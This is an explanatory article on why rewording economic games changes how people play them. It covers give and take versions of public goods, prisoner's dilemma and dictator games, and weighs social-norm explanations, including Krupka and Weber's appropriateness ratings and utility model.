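# Why the wording of an economic game changes how people play it, and whether social norms explain it

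## The games, the payoffs and the kinds of framing

Economic games are small decision problems that researchers set for volunteers, usually for real money, to study how people cooperate and share. They can describe the same game in different ways. Suppose four people each receive 20 tokens and decide, privately and at the same time, how many to put into a shared fund. Under another description, the four start with nothing, the fund already holds 80 tokens, and each person decides how many to withdraw, up to 20. In both versions, each token in the fund at the end pays 0.4 money units to each of the four, and each token a player holds pays 1 unit to that player alone. Putting in 15 tokens in the first version therefore has the same effect on everyone's payoff as taking out 5 in the second. Yet in many experiments, people play the two versions differently.

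Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) ran experiments with these same numbers in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*. They had two kinds of everyday situation in mind. People create a shared good by contributing to it in charity, volunteering and teamwork, while common pastures and biodiversity already exist and people maintain them by limiting what they take.

A frame is the description of a game that its players read. A framing effect is a difference in how people play under two descriptions of a game with the same choices and payoffs. Economists and psychologists disagree about why framing effects happen. One prominent explanation is that wording changes which actions people think others find acceptable, and people choose accordingly. Others think wording changes what people expect the other players to do, how they feel, whether they understand the rules,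 or which personal morals come to mind.

### Three games

The game with the fund is a public goods game: each member of the group gains by keeping money, but all of them gain more if everyone puts money in. Call the first description the give version and the second the take version. If g is the number of tokens a player puts in, that player's payoff in the give version is

20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all g)

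and if t is the number of tokens a player takes out, the payoff in the take version is

t + 0.4 × (80 − sum of all t).

These two formulas are equivalent. A player who withdraws t tokens leaves 20 − t in the fund, which has the same effect as contributing g = 20 − t. Substituting t = 20 − g into the take formula turns its first term into 20 − g. The four withdrawals then add up to 80 minus the sum of all g, and subtracting that from 80 leaves the sum of all g, as in the give formula.

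If everyone cooperates fully, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody cooperates, each earns 20. If one player keeps 20 tokens while the other three leave all of theirs in the fund, the fund holds 60. The free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44 and the others earn 24 each.

A player who moves one token from their own hands into the fund gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, although the four players together receive 1.6. The loss is the same whatever the others do, so a player who wants only money should contribute nothing, or withdraw everything. If all four players are like that, the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone) is for everyone to free ride.

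The prisoner's dilemma is a similar conflict between two people, who each either cooperate or defect. Defecting against a cooperator pays most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, used a graded form in which players choose how far to cooperate. Each player holds 100 Talers, a laboratory currency, and may transfer any part of it to the other, who receives double. Both end with 200 if they both transfer everything, and with 100 if neither transfers anything. If one transfers everything and the other nothing, the first ends with nothing and the second with 300. The take version has the same payoffs, but each player instead decides how much of the *other's* 100 Talers to take, and whatever they leave is doubled for the other player.

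In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money between themselves and a recipient who has no say. The dictator has nobody else's move to predict, so the game is useful for testing explanations that depend on such predictions. In the take version, the money starts with the recipient, and the dictator can take some or all of it. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) treats this as a separate variant, though a self-interested dictator would leave the recipient with nothing in either version. Dictators in experiments are often more generous. A 2011 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Engel, which *Taking games* cites, found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money.

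### Why payoffs alone predict no difference

A purely self-interested player has no reason to care about any of these redescriptions. But people give and contribute money in experiments, which shows that many of them are not purely self-interested. Economists therefore built theories of social preferences, in which people also care how much money others get. As originally stated, these theories don't explain framing effects either, at least not through any change in what people want.

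Framing effects are hard to explain with theories of outcome-based preferences, because these theories do not take a game's wording as an input. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, call a preference outcome-based if it depends only on who is involved and how much money each combination of choices pays each of them. Contributing 15 tokens and withdrawing 5 pay everyone the same amounts, given matching choices by the others, so an outcome-based preference must rank the two actions identically, whether the player is selfish, generous, envious or devoted to equality.

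A well-known example comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. In their model people dislike inequality, and they dislike it at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. For a group of four, a player with payoff x, facing three others with payoffs y, gets utility

x − (α/3) × [sum of max(y − x, 0)] − (β/3) × [sum of max(x − y, 0)].

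The number α measures how much the player minds each unit of being behind, on average across the others, and β measures the same for being ahead. β lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than α. Suppose a player's three partners all cooperate fully. Free riding pays the player 44, which is 20 more than each partner gets, while cooperating gives everyone 32. For a player with β = 0.3, free riding has a utility of 44 − 0.3 × 20 = 38, so this player free rides. For a player with β = 0.7, its utility is only 44 − 0.7 × 20 = 30, so this player prefers to cooperate. Both calculations are the same in the give and take versions because the formula uses only final payoffs.

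Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, consider whether the theory could be saved by letting β change with the description. If people minded being ahead more in the give version than in the take version, the model would fit a higher rate of cooperation in the give version. But the model doesn't explain why β would change, so this mostly restates the puzzle. Andreoni (1994), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, rules out a related explanation, that people care about how much they *change* another person's payoff. Matching actions change that payoff equally in both versions, so this concern can't explain the difference.

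Payoff-only theories still allow people to behave differently in the same game. If the other three players contribute nothing, the player with β = 0.7 can keep everything, which gives a payoff of 20 and no inequality. Contributing all 20 tokens would leave this player with 8 and the others with 28 each, so the player would have less money and the outcome would be less fair. With the same preferences, this player therefore wants to contribute everything when the others do and nothing when they don't. In a group of four such people, universal cooperation is an equilibrium, and so are universal free riding and every common contribution in between.

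Not every social preference has this effect. Someone who cared only about the group's total earnings would contribute everything, whatever the others did. But when a game has several equilibria, what people do depends on what they expect, and a description might change their expectations without changing their preferences. The argument from beliefs rests on this possibility. A payoff-only theory allows for it, though it rules out a change in how a player ranks the outcomes.

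### What researchers change when they change the frame

Researchers use "framing" for several different manipulations and disagree on how to sort them. In *Another frame, another game*, Gerlach and Jaeger (2016) distinguish valence framing from context framing. In *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010) reserve "valence" for changes in where the money starts and use "label" for changes in wording alone. Because the terms vary between papers, it is safer to ask what each manipulation changes.

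| What changes | Example | Same game? |
|---|---|---|
| The title | "Community Game" or "Wall Street Game" | Yes, strictly |
| The names of actions | "I cooperate" and "I cheat", or "A" and "B" | Yes, strictly |
| Stress on benefit or harm | Investing in the fund helps others, or investing privately hurts them | Yes, if the total payoffs stay equal |
| Give or take wording | Put tokens in, or take them out | Yes, if every contribution has a matching withdrawal |
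| Who holds the money at the start | 20 tokens with each player, or 80 in the fund | Same final choices and payoffs, different starting point |
| The available options | The dictator may also take money from the recipient | No |

The top two rows are labels. They are the cleanest cases because a researcher can change a word or two in the instructions without changing any rules.

Stressing benefit or harm takes more care, because the payoffs have to stay the same. In Andreoni's experiment, five players each had 60 tokens. A token invested privately earned its owner one cent, and a token invested in the group earned all five players half a cent each. One set of instructions explained that group investments benefit everybody. The other explained that each token invested privately reduces the other players' earnings by half a cent each. On its own, the second explanation would describe a game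 with lower payoffs, because players would lose money from others' private investments and gain nothing from others' group investments. Andreoni therefore added automatic earnings of 120 cents per round to the second version, which is what a player would receive if all four others put all their tokens into the group investment (4 × 60 × ½). This makes the payoffs identical under both descriptions. If everyone invests all their tokens in the group, each player earns 150 cents, and if nobody invests any, each earns 60.

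Give and take versions usually differ in both their wording and who holds the tokens at the start, since people can only withdraw tokens from a fund that already contains some. Capping withdrawals at 20 tokens per player keeps the two versions the same game, because a higher limit would allow choices with no counterpart in the give version. Changing who holds the money at the start still meets the definition of a frame, because the choices and final payoffs match. But it is more than a change of vocabulary, since players may reasonably feel differently about tokens that were theirs to begin with. Goerg and colleagues tried to separate the two changes by avoiding the words "give" and "take" in their instructions and changing only the direction of the transfer. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 Talers in both versions, and the difference lies in whose money each player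 controls.

Experiments can also combine a give or take choice with wording about benefit or harm. Instructions for a take version may stress the harm done by withdrawing tokens or the benefit of leaving them in place. If an experiment compares a give version worded around benefit with a take version worded around harm, either change, or both, could explain a difference in contributions. Cartwright and Ramalingam, in *Framing effects in public good games*, varied the two separately in games with equivalent payoffs.

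Adding an option to a game changes the choices players have, so its effects aren't framing effects, although discussions of framing often include them. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which the economist John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70% gave something, and $2.50 was a common gift. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20% took the dollar. This is hard to explain with outcome-based preferences, because someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking $1 is also allowed.

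### Three kinds of norm

Explaining framing effects by norms requires distinguishing three kinds of norm that ordinary speech does not separate. An injunctive norm is a shared view of what people should or should not do in a situation. A descriptive norm is what people in that situation commonly do. A personal norm is what an individual thinks right, whatever others think.

In an office kitchen, for example, most of the staff may leave their dirty cups in the sink, which is the descriptive norm. Even so, nearly all of them would agree that people ought to wash their own cups, which is the injunctive norm. One employee may privately see nothing wrong with leaving a cup, since the company pays a cleaner. This is a personal norm, and the employee might still wash up when a colleague walks in.

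Experiments do not always distinguish the three. In the studies that Capraro and colleagues review, researchers sometimes ask people which action is socially appropriate and sometimes which is morally right. The answers may coincide, but a person can know what others would approve of and still disagree with them.

The social-norm account of framing is mainly about injunctive norms. On this account, players care about both money and how acceptable others would find their actions, an idea that later work turned into a formal model. If people find taking 5 tokens out of a fund less acceptable than putting 15 in, the wording can change what a player wants to do, even though the payoffs are the same.

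## What happened when only the wording changed in group games

Changing only the wording of public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas has had mixed results. Some experimenters have found large effects, others have found none, and a few have found more cooperation under the wording they expected to discourage it. Any explanation of framing effects, whether or not it relies on norms, has to account for when they occur.

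### Stressing the benefit or the harm

The best-known case in public goods games is Andreoni's experiment, which compared wording about the benefit of investing in the group with wording about the harm of investing privately. Andreoni put players into new groups each round and told them only their group's total, so nobody could build a reputation or reward a particular partner.

Andreoni found that people cooperated more when the instructions stressed the benefit than when they stressed the harm, even though the possible outcomes were the same. *Social framing and cooperation* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the harm wording also produced twice as many complete free riders. Andreoni's explanation was that the good feeling from doing good is stronger than the bad feeling from doing harm.

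Andreoni thought the result might at least partly explain why people cooperate fairly often in public goods experiments but rarely in experiments on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, where each user's harvest leaves less for the rest. Experimenters usually describe public goods games in terms of benefits and common-pool games in terms of harm.

*Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* (Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, 2019) tested that idea with 312 students in Oslo. First, 108 of the students played a close copy of Andreoni's game in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, a player divided 60 tokens between account A, where a token paid 20 units to every member of the group, and account B, where it paid 40 units to the player alone. In the positive version, players read that they would receive 20 units for each token another member put into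 A. In the negative version, they read that they would lose 20 units for each token another member put into B. Players in the negative version received fixed earnings of 4,000 units instead of 400 to make up for these losses.

Players put 46% of their tokens into account A under the positive wording and 26% under the negative wording. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. Contributions fell over the ten rounds, as they usually do in public goods games, but the gap between the two versions showed no clear trend as players gained experience.

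### When other people's cooperation weakens the incentive

In that game, moving a token from B to A costs its owner 20 units whatever the others do. With many real resources, the gain from taking more depends on what others do. A fishing crew, for example, gains more from an extra day at sea if the other boats stay in harbour. Isaksen and colleagues therefore tried the two wordings in two more games, in which a selfish player has more reason to defect when the others cooperate.

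One was a non-linear public goods game, in which the fund pays less per token as it grows. If the group puts a total of X tokens into account A, each member receives (480 − X) × X units from the fund. Players also earn 80 units for each of their own tokens in A and 400 for each token in B. Moving one more token from B to A therefore costs a player 320 units and adds about 480 − 2X to their return from the fund. This raises the player's earnings as long as X is below 80. A selfish player therefore contributes 20 tokens if the other three members have contributed 60 in total, and none if they have contributed 80. Four selfish players contribute 20 tokens each, but the group earns most when each contributes 50.

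The other was a common-pool game. A token in account A pays a safe 40 units. A token in account B extracts from a shared resource and earns 240 units minus the total number of tokens the group has put in B. Four selfish players would each put 40 tokens in B, but the group does best if each puts in 25. A player can gain by extracting more when the others hold back. If the other three each put in 25, the fourth earns 4,900 units by doing the same and 6,300 by putting in all 60.

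Selfish play means something different in each game, so Isaksen and colleagues measured cooperation on a common scale, where 0% is what selfish players would do and 100% is what would earn the group the most.

| Game | Groups | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods | 27 | 46% | 26% |
| Non-linear public goods | 12 | 21% | 18% |
| Common pool | 39 | −3% | −13% |

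The negative figures in the common-pool game mean that players extracted more than selfish players would have. In that game, a gap of 10 points between the wordings appeared, but only from the fourth round on. The probability of such a gap arising by chance is just under 5% in a simple comparison, but 12% in a regression that allows for group members influencing each other.

Isaksen and colleagues conclude that positive wording will do little for fisheries, forests and similar resources. This seems fair for the common-pool game, where neither wording raised cooperation above the selfish level. The evidence from the non-linear game is much weaker. With only 12 groups, the margin of error runs from about 30 points less cooperation under the negative wording to about 24 points more. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one in the linear game.

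An earlier experiment gives some support to their reading. Isaksen and colleagues report that in 1999 Willinger and Ziegelmeyer found a framing effect in a different non-linear game. The return on the private account varied but the return on the fund did not, so other people's contributions did not reduce anyone's incentive to contribute. If both results hold, the framing effect disappears when one person's cooperation makes it more profitable for the next person to defect, not simply because payoffs are non-linear.

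### Changing the name of the game

Changing a game's title is a much smaller change than explaining its payoffs differently. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They ran one experiment with Stanford undergraduates and another, in Hebrew, with Israeli pilots. In each experiment, half the players played it as the Wall Street Game and the other half as the Community Game.

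People who knew the players also predicted how they would behave. These predictors greatly underestimated how much the game's title would affect cooperation, both in the first round and over the whole game. They also relied on players' reputations for being cooperative or not, but reputation did not predict who cooperated and who defected.

Character may still influence how people play. A reputation among acquaintances may be a poor guide to behaviour in an unfamiliar game for money. Bernold and colleagues measured generosity more directly, by having participants make 15 choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. When participants then played a public goods game under the Community title, the more generous ones contributed more, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Under the Wall Street title, the correlation was only 0.21, too weak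 to distinguish from chance. The title may therefore affect how closely people's play reflects their generosity, as well as how much they cooperate on average.

The same experiment's results on average contributions, though, only partly support Liberman and colleagues. Bernold and colleagues ran it in Zurich and analysed the choices of 178 students. They gave each session one of four titles: Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or simply Game. The title appeared on the front page of the instructions and at the top of every part, and participants had to type it into the computer before they could begin.

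The students first played a public goods game once, with 20 points each. The titles made no significant difference to contributions. The average was 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.7 in the Wall Street Game, a small difference that was the opposite of what was expected. The students then played ten more rounds, with new partners each time. Contributions started at roughly the same level under all four titles and diverged from the second round on. Over the ten rounds, contributions averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game, 9.7 in the Environment Game, 8.4 in the game with no special title and 7.7 in the Wall Street Game. In the Wall Street Game, they fell from 10.6 points in the first round to 4.8 in the last.

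A gap that opens only with repetition could mean that titles affect how people react to disappointing partners, but it could also be partly luck. Bernold and colleagues held just two sessions per title, and players met new partners from the same session in every round. A few people who contributed little early on could have lowered contributions throughout their session, and so lowered the average for that title.

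After the game, the students could also donate part of their earnings to a carbon-offset project in the Alps. Those who had played the Community Game had contributed the most during the game but donated the smallest share of their earnings, 3.7%, compared with 6.5% after the game with no special title and 9.2% after the Environment Game.

Other experiments with titles also had conflicting results. Bernold and colleagues cite two from 2012 in which people cooperated more in a one-round prisoner's dilemma when it had the Community title than when its title referred to Wall Street or profit. But they also cite a 2009 public goods experiment by Brandts and Schwieren in which people contributed less under a Community title than under the title Stock Exchange Game. Dufwenberg and colleagues found that people contributed less under a Community title than under a neutral one, and suggested that the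 word had negative associations for their German participants.

### Putting money in or taking it out

Give and take versions have produced the most results, and probably the most confusing ones. By 2015, at least 17 published experiments had compared give with take wording, or benefit with harm, in linear public goods games. Eight found more cooperation under the give or benefit wording, seven found no difference, and two found more under the take or harm wording. The table sorts them by whether players kept the same partners.

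| Partners | More cooperation in give | No difference | More cooperation in take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group every round | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| New group every round | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| One round only | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Five out of six experiments favoured the give version when players met new people each round, compared with only one out of six when they kept the same partners. These counts give small and large experiments equal weight, and a result of "no difference" may only mean that an experiment had too few players to detect one.

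An experiment at the University of South Dakota directly tested whether such features matter. In it, 252 undergraduates played 15 rounds in groups of three. Each round, a student could put up to 80 tokens into a fund or, in the take version, withdraw up to 80 from it. Each token left in the fund paid 0.75 to every member of the group. Some students kept the same partners, while others got new ones each round. After each round, some learned only their group's total, while others also saw what each member had done.

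The results don't fit the pattern in the table. In the first round, students cooperated more in the *take* version, whether or not they would keep their partners. Over all 15 rounds, the version made no significant difference to average cooperation among students who changed partners, even though the *give* version had nearly always produced more cooperation under that arrangement. The evidence is limited because each combination of conditions had only two separate pools of players. The linear game in Oslo is another exception because its groups stayed together but showed a large effect.

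Among students who kept their partners, those in the take version who saw each member's choices cooperated most. They contributed an estimated 21 tokens more than students in the give version who saw only totals, but these groups differed in both wording and information. Among students who all saw individual choices, those in the take version contributed an estimated 11 or so tokens more, which could easily be due to chance.

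The students' most extreme choices are more informative than the averages. Among those who kept their partners and saw only totals, the odds of contributing nothing were 9.5 times as high in the take version as in the give version. When students in the take version also saw individual choices, contributing nothing was about as common, but full cooperation was much more common, with odds 6.8 times as high as in the give version with totals only.

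A wording that drives people to both extremes can leave the average unchanged. If half of a group contributes 80 tokens each and the other half nothing, the average is 40, the same as when everyone contributes 40. Such a split also makes averages vary more from one small experiment to the next, which could explain some of the contradictory results.

Results from prisoner's dilemmas with give and take versions are no more consistent. In *The Janus Face of Cooperation*, Walkowitz and Goerg (2007) had Palestinian and Israeli participants play a graded prisoner's dilemma presented either positively or negatively. The Palestinians cooperated substantially more in the positive version, while the Israelis showed no effect.

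### An administrator who shares or takes

In all these games, the wording describes each player's choice about their own contribution. Camera, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game*, instead changed the description of a decision about money that a group had already collected. Four players each receive 10 points and decide how many to contribute. The computer then randomly picks one of them as administrator, who either provides the public good, which pays every member half of the total, or expropriates the total and keeps it. If the group has collected 20 points, providing pays 10 points to each of the four and expropriating pays 20 to the administrator alone.

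Camera and colleagues changed only how they described this last choice. In the share version, the administrator's default plan was to keep the money, and the alternative was to invest it and share the proceeds. In the take version, the default plan was to provide the public good, and the alternative was to take everything. The 180 participants were students at Chapman University in California, with 15 groups in each version and 15 more in an ordinary public goods game with no administrator.

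When the students played once, each decided what to do if chosen as administrator. In the share version 63% provided the public good, compared with 47% in the take version. When they played 15 more rounds, the figures were 74% and 60%. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the repeated game, but fell just short of it in the single game. Provision started higher in the share version but declined, and by the later rounds the two versions were close.

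Administrators provided less often in the take version, where providing was the default, so a tendency to go along with the existing plan can't explain the result. The word "take" also did not make expropriation rarer, though it might have if people avoid actions with unpleasant names.

The wording had no significant effect on contributions. When they played once, students contributed an average of 4.7 points in the share version and 4.0 in the take version. In the repeated game, they contributed an average of 4.3 and 3.6. Groups also earned less in total in the take version in both games, but neither difference was statistically significant.

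Between the single game and the repeated one, Camera and colleagues asked students to rate how socially acceptable each action was. Students earned a bonus for matching the most common rating among the other members of their group, so they had a reason to report the shared view and not just their own. Their ratings of providing and expropriating were similar in the two versions, even though administrators' choices differed. This makes it harder to explain the difference in choices by norms. But students rated each action without knowing how much the group had contributed, and Camera and colleagues point out that opinions might differ about expropriating a large sum from generous partners.

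### What an explanation has to account for

A meta-analysis could show how large the typical effect is, but the most extensive recent one on the rules of such games did not compare give and take versions. In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) combined 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and linear public goods games to examine features such as group size, communication, punishment, payment and whether partners stayed together. Their supplementary information shows that they treated contributing to a fund and withdrawing from a common pool as a single type of choice.

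The option to punish other players raised cooperation by about 0.6 standard deviations, according to 214 estimates from 91 studies. But all the features in the main model together explained only about 13% of the variation in cooperation rates. Wording may account for some of the rest, but the analysis cannot separate its effect from chance or from differences in populations and procedures.

An explanation therefore has to account for several specific results. The effect in the linear game in Oslo was large and lasted for ten rounds, while in Zurich a title had no effect at first and a considerable one later. The word "community" has raised cooperation in some places and lowered it in others. A take version can produce more free riders and more full cooperators at the same time. Some of these contradictions are probably noise from small samples. A sufficiently flexible account of norms, beliefs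 or feelings could fit each of the others once the result is known, so an explanation has to identify something that researchers can measure separately from people's choices, and that changes when the wording has an effect and stays the same when it has none.

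## The case for social norms

Supporters of the norm explanation point to how acceptable people collectively judge each action to be, which researchers can measure separately from choices. They argue that new wording can make an action seem more or less acceptable even when the payoffs stay the same, and that people will give up some money to do what others find acceptable. If both are true, people who have never played a game should be able to tell researchers in advance which choices a new description will discourage.

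### Norms judge actions

The social theorist Jon Elster wrote in 1989 that the simplest norms tell people to do something or not to do it. Such a rule doesn't specify who ends up with how much. The economists Krupka and Weber (2013) started from this idea in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. If norms govern actions, two actions with the same outcome, such as putting 15 tokens into a fund and taking 5 out, can fall under different norms.

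Norms are also shared. As Krupka and Weber (2008) explained in an earlier version of their paper, a person believes both that others in the group find an action appropriate or inappropriate and that those others assume the person knows this. People may then comply because others could punish or reward them, or because they would feel ashamed or proud. Krupka and Weber's argument works with either motive.

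*How language framing shapes the perception of social norms* (Kuang and Bicchieri, 2024) reviews research from several fields and lists five ways that wording could change what looks acceptable. Wording can redirect attention, lead people to infer what the context calls for, shift their point of comparison, affect how much they trust the speaker, and stir emotions. The word "take", for example, may shift the point of comparison by suggesting that the money already belongs to someone else. A title such as "Community Game" may lead players to infer what sort of situation they are in.

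Kuang and Bicchieri also write that the field needs a comprehensive model of how these processes work together. Without one, researchers can't tell from a game's description which norm it will bring to mind, so they have to measure the norm each time. Emotion is one of these processes, so evidence that a frame affects people's emotions does not by itself count against the norm explanation.

### When people comply

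The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an influential account of why people follow norms. According to *Social Norms* (2011), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry she co-wrote, people prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it (empirical expectations) and expect others to think that one ought to follow it (normative expectations). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a social norm, because people do it whatever they expect of others. In the office kitchen described earlier, everyone agrees that people should wash their cups, but most don't. On Bicchieri's account, an employee who knows this will probably leave a dirty cup too.

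These expectations can be wrong. The encyclopedia describes a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would do so. A frame could therefore change a perceived norm without changing anyone's opinion.

Bicchieri's account also makes the norm explanation harder to separate from the main alternative. If people comply only when they expect others to comply, a frame could raise cooperation just by making players more optimistic about each other. Krupka and Weber consider only what people think one should do.

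Both versions assume that people will give up money to do what is expected of them. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, devised a task to test this at Maastricht University. A participant moves a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights, each of which turns green after five seconds. The participant starts with €8 and loses €0.08 for each second the task takes. Someone who ignores the lights earns about €6, and waiting at all of them reduces that to about €4. Waiting helps nobody, but the instructions include the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green."

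When the instructions stated the rule, 62.5% of participants waited at every light. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov gave 48 other people the same task but replaced the rule with a remark about when the lights change. Only 12.5% of them waited at every light, and the average waiting time fell from 22.5 to 10.4 seconds. The choices and payoffs were the same, so this is a very large framing effect. Outcome-based preferences can't explain it, because the task affects nobody else's money.

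*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) had a much larger sample, with 14,034 participants. The main task had one traffic light, and waiting for it cost participants more than half of their money. Even so, 70% waited. When participants first had to answer questions about what each choice would earn them, 58% waited. In a version with no traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60% followed the rule.

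The same researchers also tested whether compliance depends on expectations. They asked 158 people what they would do if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. 35% said they would wait if at most a fifth disapproved, and 56% said they would if more than four fifths did. Another 159 people made the same decision for various shares of others following the rule, and compliance rose from 29% to 56% as that share increased.

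These averages fit Bicchieri's account, but individuals varied. About a fifth of people would wait whatever others did or thought, and about three in ten would never wait. Another three in ten would wait only if enough others complied or disapproved of breaking the rule, and the rest showed no consistent pattern. Because Gächter and colleagues varied one kind of expectation at a time, their results can't show whether people need both to follow the rule.

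Both traffic-light experiments support the premise that people will give up money to follow rules. They are less informative about ordinary framing effects, because an experimenter stated the rule outright. In a Community Game, nobody tells the players to cooperate, so they have to work out what others would approve of.

### A formula for the trade-off

Krupka and Weber combined money and norms in a formula for how attractive an action is:

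u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a)

In this formula, a is an action, such as giving $2, and u(a) is its utility, or overall score. The player has π(a) dollars after the action, and β is the weight the player puts on each dollar. N(a) is the action's appropriateness rating, from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). The norm weight, γ, is how much the player cares about appropriateness. A player with γ = 0 always takes the action that pays the most.

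If two descriptions of a game offer the same payoffs, π is the same in both. Krupka and Weber treat β and γ as stable features of a person, so a frame can change behaviour only by changing N. Researchers can test this by measuring N under each description. If the theory is right, the ratings should account for the change in behaviour without any change in β or γ.

The formula also rates every available action, while some other theories of norms identify one right action and treat all others as equally wrong. These ratings matter because people may agree under both descriptions that an equal split is best, yet choose differently if the new description makes some of the other options look worse.

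### Asking people who never played

Krupka and Weber compared two dictator games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give any whole number of dollars. In the bully game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5 in whole dollars. In both games, the dictator chooses among the same 11 divisions of $10.

To measure the norms, Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan who never played either game. They described the standard game to 107 of them and the bully game to the other 92, so that nobody began by comparing the two. Each person rated each of the 11 actions as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.

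Like the students in Camera and colleagues' experiment, the raters could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating. At the end of a session, the experimenters picked one situation and one of its actions at random, and anyone whose rating of that action matched won $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan. This makes the task a coordination game, in which people do best by all giving the same answer but can't talk to each other. Krupka and Weber expected the raters to use their shared social norm to guess what others would answer. They left out a neutral rating because raters might have chosen the midpoint as an easy way to match.

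Krupka and Weber then scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and took the average for each action.

| Final money (dictator, recipient) | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
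| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take $0 | 0.93 |

Raters considered the equal split the most appropriate action in both games and keeping everything the least appropriate. Between these extremes, they judged taking more harshly than giving. Giving $4 and taking $1 both result in a split of $6 and $4, but raters most often called giving $4 somewhat appropriate and taking $1 somewhat inappropriate. The differences between the games for final splits from $9 and $1 to $6 and $4 are far too large to be due to chance. The difference for keeping everything is smaller and less certain, perhaps because raters already judged it so harshly in the standard game.

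Raters may simply have reported what they expected dictators to do. Krupka and Weber reply that, if so, raters must have expected nearly everyone to split the money equally, which is far from how dictators behave. Other researchers have since used the method widely and raised further objections to it.

### Testing the ratings with real money

Krupka and Weber used the ratings to make two predictions about the bully game. More dictators should split the money equally, because every way of keeping more than half is rated lower than in the standard game. But among those who keep more than half, a larger share should keep everything, because leaving the recipient a little gains them less approval. Taking $3 and leaving the recipient $2 is rated only 0.23 higher than taking everything, whereas in the standard game giving $2 is rated 0.36 higher than giving nothing.

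They tested this with 106 new dictators, all Carnegie Mellon University students who volunteered after lectures. In the standard game, the dictator's envelope held ten $1 bills and the recipient's was empty. In the bully game, each envelope held five bills. Dictators went into the hallway one at a time, moved bills between the envelopes in private, and dropped the recipient's envelope into a sealed box. Neither the experimenters nor the recipients could find out what a particular dictator had done, so fear of punishment or blame can't explain much of the result.

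Dictators gave recipients an average of $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Nine dictators gave away more than half. Among the rest, 8 of 48 split the money equally in the standard game, compared with 18 of 49 in the bully game. In a simple comparison, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. In Krupka and Weber's regression, which accounts for class size and similarities within each session, the figure is below 0.1%.

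The evidence for the other prediction is weaker. Of the dictators who kept more than half, 16 of 40 kept everything in the standard game and 16 of 31 did in the bully game. The difference is in the predicted direction and is statistically significant in the regression. But in a simple comparison of the counts, a gap this large would occur by chance alone about a third of the time.

The two games also differ in who holds the money at the start, as in most comparisons of give and take versions, so the result isn't only about the words "give" and "take". This difference could be part of the norm, because the raters read about the same starting amounts that the players had.

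### A worked example

Krupka and Weber estimated the two weights from the dictators' choices, using the average ratings from the people who never played. They found β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. In the standard game, keeping all $10 then scores

0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.80) = 5.07

and the equal split scores

0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90.

With these weights, a dictator slightly prefers keeping everything to splitting equally. The bully game has the same payoffs and weights, but the ratings are −0.90 for keeping everything and 0.93 for the equal split. Keeping everything now scores 4.89 and the equal split 5.01, so the dictator prefers the equal split.

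Real dictators don't all choose the action with the highest score, so Krupka and Weber used a logit formula, which turns scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(u(a)) ÷ [sum of exp(u) over all 11 actions]

Players are more likely to choose an action with a higher score, but every action has some chance of being chosen. This allows for differences between people and for motives that the formula leaves out. The probabilities below are calculated from the estimated weights and the average ratings.

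| Choice | Standard, predicted | Standard, observed | Bully, predicted | Bully, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Leave the recipient $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| Split equally | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| Leave the recipient more than half | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

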